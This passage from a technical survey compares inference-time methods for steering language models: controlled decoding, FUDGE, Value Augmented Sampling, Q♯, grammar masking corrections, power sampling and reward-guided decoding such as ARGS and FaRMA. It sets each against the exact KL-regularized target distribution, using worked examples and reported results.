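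The omitted terms sum to $\beta$ times the divergence of the base model's completions from the optimally steered completions. By the regret identity, this sum equals the regularized reward that steering the remaining tokens optimally would add.

For rewards of 0 or 1 with success probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this case. To second order, the correction is largest when the base model succeeds half the time.

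In the toy example, the rewards after A have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, while those after B are always 0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the first two terms of the expansion give A a value of 0.625, close to the exact 0.620. At $\beta = 0.25$, they give 1.0, while the exact value is 0.83. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series for A converges only when $\beta$ is above about 0.32.

The next table compares controlled decoding, using exact average values, with exact sampling from the tilted distribution.

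| $\beta$ | Rule | Probability of starting with A | Expected reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled decoding | 0.475 | 0.662 | 0.608 |
| 1 | Exact | 0.505 | 0.666 | 0.610 |
| 0.25 | Controlled decoding | 0.401 | 0.753 | 0.688 |
| 0.25 | Exact | 0.716 | 0.874 | 0.741 |
| 0.1 | Controlled decoding | 0.269 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
| 0.1 | Exact | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.865 |

The whole difference comes from the first token. The second token completes the response, so its average value is the reward itself and the two rules coincide. The base model scores 0.55 on the regularized objective. Controlled decoding achieves 97% of the possible improvement at $\beta = 1$, 72% at 0.25 and 41% at 0.1.

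Its expected reward peaks at about 0.754, near $\beta = 0.26$. Shrinking $\beta$ further strengthens the steering but lowers the expected reward towards 0.6.

Choosing a different $\beta$ can't fully fix the rule. At $\beta = 0.25$, controlled decoding has an expected reward of 0.753 and a divergence of 0.26 from the base model. A tilted distribution with $\beta$ of about 0.41 has the same divergence but a higher expected reward of 0.789.

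### When the two rules agree

Renormalizing the probabilities cancels any factor shared by all candidate tokens, so the two rules agree at a prefix whenever the omitted terms are equal for every candidate. This happens, for example, if the reward distributions following each token differ only by a constant shift.

It also happens when the reward is a sum of per-token terms, $r = \sum_i f_i(y_i)$, and the base model draws each token independently of the earlier ones. The exponential value then splits into a part for the tokens already written and a part for the rest:

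$$V_{\exp}(x, y_{1:h}) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i \le h} f_i(y_i)\Big) \prod_{i > h} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{f_i(y_i)/\beta}\big].$$

The product on the right is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. Counting how often a letter appears in a random string satisfies both conditions. Ordinary text doesn't, because each word changes the probabilities of later words.

The rules also approach each other when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards. If the rewards lie in a range of width $R$, Hoeffding's lemma limits the omitted terms to $R^2/(8\beta)$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the exact weight of a token is at most 13% larger than its controlled-decoding weight. At $\beta = 0.25$, it can be up to 7.4 times as large. The regret of controlled decoding over the whole response is also at most $R^2/(8\beta)$, whatever the length, but this bound is weak because the unsteered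 base model meets it too.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the exact weight $1 + p(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ and the controlled-decoding weight $e^{p/\beta}$ both increase with $p$, so the two rules always rank tokens in the same order. Greedy steering would choose the same token under either rule, but sampling can give very different results. The next table shows the factor by which each rule favours the better of two tokens, relative to the base model, at $\beta = 0.1$.

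| Success probabilities after the two tokens | Controlled decoding | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Controlled decoding gives too much weight to differences between promising prefixes and too little to differences between poor ones. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the exact factor approaches the ratio of the two success probabilities, while the controlled-decoding factor grows without limit. Both formulas need only $p$, so a developer with a scorer trained on such rewards can switch to the exact rule without retraining it.

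### Conditioning on a yes/no attribute

CD-FUDGE takes its name from an older system with a different decoding rule. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steer text towards a yes/no attribute $a$, such as formality. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h}, a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\; P(a \mid x, y_{1:h+1}).$$

A classifier learns the last factor, the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. FUDGE multiplies by this probability without exponentiating it, which is exact for conditioning on the attribute as a hard constraint on the finished text.

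The rule remains exact when a finished text $y$ has the attribute only with some probability $s(y)$, such as the chance that a reader finds it helpful. With $r = \log s$ and $\beta = 1$, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $s$, so the exponential value is the average of $s$. If the toy rewards are such probabilities, FUDGE starts with A 45% of the time, which is the correct rate for that target.

The distinction matters for controlled decoding because Mudgal and colleagues use a log-probability of this kind as their helpfulness and harmlessness reward. Suppose that after one token half the endings have $s = 0.99$ and half have $s = 0.0001$, while after another token every ending has $s = 0.05$. If the base model gives the two tokens equal probability, FUDGE makes the first about 10 times as likely as the second. Controlled decoding at $\beta = 1$ makes the second about 5 times as likely as the first, because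 the very negative value of $\log 0.0001$ pulls the first token's average reward below the second's.

In practice, FUDGE is only approximate, because its classifier makes errors and it considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. To combine several attributes, it multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prefix. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant could strengthen the steering, but they don't do so because it departs from Bayes' rule.

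Their poetry experiment shows how predicting the finished text can help. A small language model, GPT2-Medium, was given the first line of a couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. It never succeeded unaided, but with FUDGE it succeeded 44% of the time. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time. In one case, the system using FUDGE had three syllables left and needed a rhyme for "fear". It wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

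### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, independently arrived at the same rule as controlled decoding. But they state as a proposition that the rule solves the whole-response problem of maximizing expected reward within a KL limit.

Their proof correctly writes the gain over the base model as a sum of the tokens' advantages, but then optimizes the distribution at one position as if this affected only that position's term. The choice of a token also determines which prefixes come later, and so how much later steering can gain. In the toy example, starting with A lowers the expected reward by 0.05 at the first step, but at $\beta = 0.25$ it lets steering at the second step add 0.48. Starting with B gains 0.05 at the first step and nothing afterwards.

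The method performed well despite this gap. On summarization, GPT-4 rated its outputs above those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, 60% of the time. It performed about as well as choosing the best of 128 complete responses, using at most a sixth of the computation. In another test, a one-billion-parameter scorer guided GPT-3.5 in using a home-search tool. When the prompt included one example, this guidance raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%.

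Estimation error affected the results. When Han and colleagues increased the scorer's training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, its squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.676 and the steered model's reward rose from 0.287 to 0.411. To save computation, the method scores only the $k$ most likely tokens and assigns their average value to all the others. Without that assigned value, the results were considerably worse.

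The average value is also convenient in practice because it is linear in the reward. A developer can train separate scorers for accuracy and conciseness, add their outputs and adjust the weights for each user. Exponential values don't combine this way, because $\mathbb{E}[e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}]$ depends on how the two rewards vary together.

### Completing the prefix with an aligned model

In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that controlled decoding scores a prefix by how the unaligned base model would finish it. They instead let an already aligned model complete the prefix, and use the completion's reward to reweight the aligned model's next-token probabilities.

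The method's ideal value is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from the prefix, without a KL penalty, which for text is the best-case value. Exponentiating it doesn't give the tilted distribution either. In the toy example at $\beta = 0.25$, responses would start with A 83% of the time, compared with 72% under the tilted distribution. The practical version can overshoot as well. If the aligned model already samples from the tilted distribution, steering it again with the same reward and the same $\beta$ raises the 72% to 92%.

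This is less of a fault given their stated goal of coming close to the maximum reward. They prove that the shortfall in expected reward is at most $\beta$ times the divergence of the reward-maximizing policy from the base model, minus a non-negative term. Here $\beta$ is the penalty used to train the aligned model. If there is a single best response, the divergence is the negative logarithm of its base-model probability, so the bound is useful when $\beta$ is small or when the base model already has a fair chance of writing that response. Their bound on the steered model's divergence from the base model grows with the length of the response.

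In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, their method earned up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding, and GPT-4 rated its responses at least as highly in about two-thirds of comparisons. But these results don't isolate the effect of the choice of value, because the methods differed in other ways. Chakraborty and colleagues had no access to the original controlled decoding code, so they used an approximate version without a trained scorer. Their own method also started from a model that had already had alignment training.

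### A counterexample and a distributional fix

Zhou and colleagues prove that the average-value rule can fail even with perfect estimates. In their example, the first choice is between a left and a right branch. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the average there is 0.05. As $\beta$ goes to zero, controlled decoding and Value Augmented Sampling always go left and earn 0.1, while the exact rule always goes right and then picks the path with reward 1.

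The failure occurs even when $\beta$ isn't extremely small. The exact rule favours the right branch once $\beta$ falls below about 0.73. At $\beta = 0.1$, with equal base-model odds, it takes the right branch 99.8% of the time, while controlled decoding takes it 38% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also show that controlled decoding can end up further from the base model than the exact rule while getting less reward. If the base model goes left with probability $p_L$ and right with probability $p_R$, the divergence of controlled decoding approaches $\log(1/p_L)$. They give $\log(1/p_R)$ as the limit for the exact rule, but this leaves out the later choice of a path that the base model takes only 5% of the time. The correct limit is $\log(1/p_R) + \log 20$. Their conclusion still holds when $p_L$ is below $0.05\,p_R$.

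Q♯ avoids the problem by learning the distribution of final rewards instead of its mean. For rewards of 0 or 1, the scorer trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For other rewards, it can divide the reward range into bins and predict the probability of each.

One could also fit $e^{r/\beta}$ directly, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the targets for rewards of 0 and 1 are 1 and about 22,000, so a few successes would dominate a squared-error loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that Q♯ approaches the optimal regularized objective with enough data, provided the scorer can represent the true reward distributions. For rewards of 0 or 1, their error bound depends on the inverse of the success probability and doesn't grow exponentially with $1/\beta$.

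### Star graphs and mathematics problems

Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on star graphs, in which several paths lead from a central node. The model receives the list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to write out the correct path. Ordinary next-token training teaches it the shortcut of picking a random first node and following that path to the end, so with $d$ paths it is right only $1/d$ of the time.

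Q♯ and controlled decoding both almost completely corrected the shortcut. Among the methods that update the model's weights, REINFORCE and RPO did no better than $1/d$, and DPO fell to zero. The success of controlled decoding is consistent with the theory. Once the model has written the first node, the rest of the path and the reward are nearly certain, so averaging the reward ignores almost no variance.

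The mathematics tests used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. One-billion-parameter scorers guided two of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama models. The accuracy figures are for single sampled answers, and the divergences are measured from the base model.

| Problems and base model | Base accuracy | Controlled decoding accuracy | Q♯ accuracy | Controlled decoding KL | Q♯ KL |
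|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate than controlled decoding in all four settings, both for single answers, where it led by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and for majority votes over eight sampled answers. The methods differed much more in their divergence from the base model, which was two to three times as large for controlled decoding. This fits the formulas for rewards of 0 or 1, under which controlled decoding gives too much weight to small differences between promising prefixes. When Zhou and colleagues reduced $\beta$ on the GSM8K validation set, the divergence of controlled decoding rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below that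 of the base model, while Q♯ was more stable.

We can't attribute the accuracy gap to the exponential value alone, because Q♯ also uses a different training loss and a second round of data collection. In separate validation tests, replacing squared error with the distributional loss added 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and the second round added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. Each of these effects is about as large as the gap between the two methods.

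All the accuracies are also far below what exact values would allow. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Zhou and colleagues used by default, steering with exact values would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of a correct answer to 96%. Errors in the learned scorer therefore probably reduce accuracy much more than the choice between the two formulas does.

A small scorer can still help a much larger model. A one-billion-parameter scorer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a three-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%. The older Llama 3 70B improved by only about one point, and its majority-vote accuracy fell slightly.

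### Averages in later methods

Later work often starts from the exact value and then replaces it with an average. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) extends Q♯ to cases with preferences between pairs of responses but no reward model. Its theorem replaces the reward with the log-odds that a completion beats a reference response, and averages the exponential of these log-odds over completions. Its implementation instead averages the probability of winning first, then converts that average.

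Here too, it matters whether we average before or after converting probabilities to odds. If half the completions beat the reference with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, which gives odds of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the exact calculation averages the odds instead and gives about 4.6. Even so, Bobbili and colleagues report results comparable to those of Q♯, which had access to the true reward.

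Methods for image generation make the same substitution. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) defines the exact value but generally recommends fitting the plain reward. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) does the same and reports that training was more stable. For language models, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also reweights tokens using a value function for expected future reward, and scores only the base model's top candidates.

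*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* justifies the substitution by noting that the average and exact values match to leading order in the scale of the reward. The paper fixes $\beta$ at 1, so increasing the reward scale has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, and it makes the match worse.

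## Scores that leave out the rest of the response

The average value misjudges prefixes whose completions vary in quality, but it still depends on those completions. Several common methods guide generation with scores that don't average over completions. Structured-output tools block tokens that would break a required format, low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token distribution separately, and ARGS applies a reward model for finished responses to unfinished ones.

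To find out what such a method really samples, we can multiply its steps together. If stepwise sampling uses the weight $w$, a complete response has probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{w(x, y_{1:h})}{N(x, y_{1:h-1})}, \qquad N(x, y_{1:h-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_h \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(x, y_{1:h})\big].$$

The normalizer $N$ makes the probabilities at each step sum to one. The intermediate terms cancel when the weight is the exponential value, but other weights generally leave a remainder, which is the method's distortion.

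### Token masks for grammars

Programs that use a language model to generate JSON, database queries or code often run a parser alongside it. At each step, the parser identifies the tokens that could still lead to valid text, and the program sets the probability of all others to zero. This mask acts as a perfect yes-or-no verifier, with a weight $w$ of 1 or 0, which guarantees the format but not the right probabilities.

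Suppose the base model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its completions after A are valid, while all of its completions after B are. Both tokens pass the mask, so masked sampling starts with A with probability 0.9. Under the base model conditioned on validity, the probability is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.083.$$

The difference comes from the normalizer $N$, which for a mask is the total base-model probability of the allowed tokens. If the second token decides whether a response that starts with A is valid, $N$ is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Dividing by $N$ makes each valid response that starts with A 100 times too likely relative to those that start with B. In general, masking produces too many responses that pass through points where the base model would usually have made an error.

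*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact at a step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. A loose format may come close to meeting this condition, but nested structures often don't, because one opening bracket can make a valid ending much less likely.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the bias with a small grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-bit string starting with 1. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. It produced one about 90% of the time without a constraint, but only 30% of the time with the mask. The masked model started with 0 about half the time, and from there the only valid string was 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, calculate that if the base model picks every bit at random,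 masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

Nie and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write strings of 16 nested brackets, at most three levels deep. Without a mask, the model had about a one-in-ten-million chance of writing a valid string. With the mask, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the correct one was 0.996, out of a maximum of 1. For sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

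They also point out that the term "lossless" can be misleading for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens and the large model check them. Engineers use the term because the method preserves the large model's distribution. With a mask, however, it preserves the masked distribution, including the bias.

### Correcting the mask

Park and colleagues propose a correction called ASAp that learns from its own samples. It begins as an ordinary mask, with a validity score of 1 for every allowed prefix. After each sample, it works backwards through the prefixes and replaces each score with the average score of the possible next tokens, counting blocked tokens as 0. The scores never fall below the true probability of a valid ending, and they converge to it as samples accumulate. In the A/B example, one response starting with A lowers A's score from 1 to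 0.01, and the next sample is drawn with the correct odds.

Real grammars have far more prefixes, so convergence is slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, and on some problems the divergence from the target barely fell. The effect on correctness also varied. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On another, masking did better, with 363 correct programs to ASAp's 69, because its bias happened to favour the most likely output.

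With fewer samples, ASAp can be worse than masking with no correction. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used ASAp to generate test files for the SQLite database engine. After 100 samples, ASAp's output was further from the target distribution than output from masking alone. Sampling without constraints and discarding invalid files was also impractical, because only 2 of 500 samples were valid.

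Their alternative revises complete responses. It starts with a masked sample, rewrites the text from some position onwards under the same mask, and accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. This rule compares how likely the two versions are under the base model and how likely each is to be proposed. The simplest variant rewrites the whole response every time, so the comparison reduces to the ratio of the two versions' products of normalizers.

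In the A/B example, that variant always accepts a move from A to B and accepts a move from B to A 1% of the time. The probability of A falls from 0.9 to about 0.16 after 20 proposals and settles at 0.083. Every intermediate response is valid, so a developer can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that test inputs generated this way ran more of the target programs' code than inputs generated by masking or ASAp.

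Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small model to predict the probability of a valid ending. The model takes the parser state and the candidate token as inputs, both of which the masking software already has. They train it on 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar, labelled by whether the finished text parses. This applies the FUDGE rule to grammar, and the mask still guarantees validity.

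The next table gives averages over 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, again with Mistral-7B. The divergence is measured from the correct distribution to each method's distribution and estimated on valid outputs from the base model.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Learned correction, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
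| Learned correction, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

ASAp did worse than the mask on 11 of the 14 grammars. The learned correction was less consistent on four database queries, and masking was still better on the only query that joined tables. The approach also needs a base model that produces valid text reasonably often. At the rate in the SQLite example, about four of 1,000 training completions would be valid.

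Another option is to change the base model so that the mask has less to remove. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and improves masked greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three structured-generation tasks.

### Low temperature and whole-response probability

Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power $\alpha > 1$ and renormalizes, where $\alpha$ is one divided by the temperature. This makes likely tokens even more likely. It is easy to assume that it has the same effect as raising the probability of the whole response to that power, which gives the power distribution

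$$\pi_{\text{pow}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}.$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that the low-temperature and power distributions differ. The power distribution is a tilted distribution whose reward is the response's own log-probability, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, with $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. Sampling from it exactly, token by token, therefore requires the exponential value for that reward. Low-temperature sampling uses only the part of that value that comes from the next token's log-probability and omits the part that depends on the rest of the response.

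Suppose A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. With $\alpha = 2$, the two kinds of sharpening favour different tokens.

| First token | Base-model probability | Probability of each response | Tokenwise sharpening | Sequence-level sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

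Tokenwise sharpening compares $0.6^2$ with $0.4^2$. Sequence-level sharpening squares each response's probability before adding the results, so it compares $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$ with $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the factor that separates the two rules. As in the factorization of the tilted distribution, they sum over all the endings of a prefix, here adding up $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\alpha$, and the probability of the earlier tokens cancels. This leaves

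$$\pi_{\text{pow}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})^{\alpha}\, \zeta(x, y_{1:h}),$$

$$\zeta(x, y_{1:h}) = \sum_{y_{h+1:H}} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{h+1:H} \mid x, y_{1:h})^{\alpha}.$$

Low-temperature sampling leaves out the factor $\zeta$, which equals 1 if the prefix has only one possible ending and shrinks as the probability spreads over more endings. In the example, $\zeta$ is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ after A and 1 after B. Nothing follows the last token, so $\zeta$ is 1 there and the two rules agree.

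The product formula gives the same result from the other direction. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that low temperature samples a response with probability

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_{h} \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:h-1})^{\alpha}},$$

where $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. Each sum in the denominator is small where the base model is uncertain about the next token. Compared with the power distribution, low temperature therefore produces too many responses that pass through uncertain points, much as masking favours those that pass through error-prone ones.

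### Does sequence-level sharpening give better answers?

Ji and colleagues illustrate why the missing factor might matter for reasoning. A model asked for 2 + 2 can plan, with probability 0.4, or guess, with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time, so the base model is right 71% of the time. At $\alpha = 4$, low temperature makes guessing more common and raises accuracy only to 74%. The power distribution raises it to 86% because it gives more weight to planning, which concentrates its probability on one response. It would give planning the same weight if that response were wrong.

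Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings to sample approximately from the power distribution. They repeatedly rewrite the end of a response and accept or reject the result according to its base-model probability. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Ji and colleagues instead estimate $\zeta$ by having the base model complete the response eight times after each of eight candidates. A ratio of noisy estimates is biased, so they apply the jackknife, a statistical correction that reduces the bias from order $1/M$ to order $1/M^2$ for $M$ completions. Removing this correction lowered accuracy by about 4% on average. *Power-SMC* (2026) reweights and resamples a population of partial responses.

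The next table shows the accuracies that Ji and colleagues report for single answers at $\alpha = 4$. HumanEval contains Python programming problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. The last column is for the models after GRPO training on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power, Metropolis–Hastings | Power, estimated $\zeta$ | GRPO |
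|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 40.9% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2% | 36.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 43.0% | 34.5% | 36.4% | 33.3% |

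Estimating $\zeta$ did better than Metropolis–Hastings in every row and was up to about ten times faster. But how much the missing factor helps depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 26 points gained over the base model. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, low temperature accounts for almost none of the gain on MATH500 but beats every other method in the table on GPQA. A majority vote over 16 ordinary responses reached 78.9% for the Qwen model on MATH500, more than either form of power sampling.

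A formula from Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, gives the condition under which further sharpening helps. Let $c(y)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{pow}}}[c(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{pow}}}\big(c(y),\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Raising $\alpha$ improves accuracy on a prompt only if the correct responses to that prompt tend to be more probable than the incorrect ones. A correlation between probability and correctness across prompts isn't enough, since the model may just be more confident on easy questions.

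Zenn and Geiping tested both relationships with models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. This relationship was strongest on MATH500 but negative for base models on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Its strength correlated with the model's accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

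For repeated answers to the same question, the correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where they were positive on average. This may explain why power sampling looks strongest on mathematics problems. No method consistently beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best settings after seeing the results.

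*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applies Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base and also finds mixed results on competition mathematics. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, the sampler solved 13.75% and greedy decoding solved 13.33%. On 90 problems from earlier years, the sampler solved 10.00% and greedy decoding solved 11.11%. The sampler gave no final answer in 22.4% of responses, compared with 12.2% for standard sampling, and 13.1% of its responses ended in repetition, compared with 6.7%. Repetitive text can be very probable under the base model, so a more accurate sampler wouldn't necessarily produce less of it.

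### Reward models applied to unfinished responses

ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", steers towards an external reward. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced it in 2024. It takes a reward model $s$ trained on finished responses and scores each candidate token by

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, s(x, y_{1:h}).$$

The program can pick the token with the highest total or sample from the resulting distribution. Most alignment projects already have a reward model, so this needs no new training.

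If the program samples, a complete response has probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_{h} s(x, y_{1:h})\big)}{\prod_h N(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The scores of all the prefixes contribute, along with the final reward. The prefix scores would cancel against the normalizers if $s$ satisfied the soft Bellman equation, but the usual training of a reward model doesn't enforce this equation.

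That training uses pairs of finished responses, $y^w$ and $y^l$, where people preferred $y^w$. It minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^w) - s(x, y^l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Rashid and colleagues objected in 2024 that this loss does not constrain the scores of prefixes, which could therefore be arbitrary. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument. In the toy example at $\beta = 0.25$, adding 1 to the score of the prefix A would multiply the odds of starting with A by about 55, even though the reward of every finished response stays the same.

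The objection is that training doesn't guarantee sensible scores for prefixes. A reward model may still give them in practice because prefixes resemble short responses, and ARGS does raise the average reward in tests.

### Training on prefixes

The alternative that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024, which they call PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes directly. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length $i$ and treats the beginning of the preferred response as the preferred beginning:

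$$-\log \sigma\big(V_\theta(x, y^w_{1:i}) - V_\theta(x, y^l_{1:i})\big).$$

This gives every prefix in the data a training signal, but a good response can start the same way as many bad ones. Rashid and colleagues (2025) construct a counterexample to their own method, PARGS. The best response and two poor ones share a prefix, while the second-best response starts with a different one. The data compare the second-best response with each of the other three. It loses to the best and beats the two poor ones, so its prefix wins two comparisons out of three. PARGS therefore scores that prefix higher by $\log 2$, or 0.69, even though only the other prefix can lead to the best response. The scores depend on which responses are in the data and how often they appear.

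Rashid and colleagues also criticize controlled decoding, using a counterexample much like Zhou and colleagues'. They conclude that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model at all. That conclusion is right for plain reward maximization but not for the regularized objective, whose exact values must depend on the base model.

### Scoring every next token at once

The method that Rashid and colleagues propose in 2025, FaRMA, aims for the best-case value. Its training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and a second loss that enforces the best-case recursion:

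$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[V_\theta(x, y_{1:i}) - \max_{y_{i+1}} V_\theta(x, y_{1:i+1})\Big]^2.$$

An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for each token in the vocabulary to compute this maximum. FaRMA's scorer has the same architecture as a language model and scores every next token in one call, so both training and generation take less computation.

Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive scorer, a prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix. In practice, the second loss uses only prefixes of preferred responses, but the maximum also covers tokens that may never follow those prefixes in the data. Overestimating the score of one such token would raise the target for the whole prefix. Even with exact best-case values, sampling from FaRMA's scores wouldn't reproduce the tilted distribution, for the same reason as in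 Transfer Q.

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored the results with a separate reward model for finished responses. The table shows average rewards with standard errors, and the time needed to generate responses for the whole test set.

| Method | Summarization reward | Minutes | Dialogue reward | Minutes |
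|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 29 | 1.24 ± 0.13 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 |

CARDS accepts or rejects longer segments of text instead of scoring each token, and PPO changes the model's weights. FaRMA is clearly faster than the other token-level methods. It called its scorer about 53 times per summary, while ARGS called its reward model about 597 times because it scored ten candidates separately at each step.

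The evidence on quality is weaker, since the averages cover only 100 summaries and 50 dialogues. FaRMA's lead over ARGS on summarization is more than twice the standard error of the difference. On dialogue, the gaps between ARGS, PARGS, FaRMA and CARDS could be due to chance. PARGS's gain over ARGS is within the error on both tasks, so these tests don't show that training on prefixes improved the reward. A FaRMA scorer half the size matched ARGS's average reward on dialogue and took 3 minutes instead of 26.

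## Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

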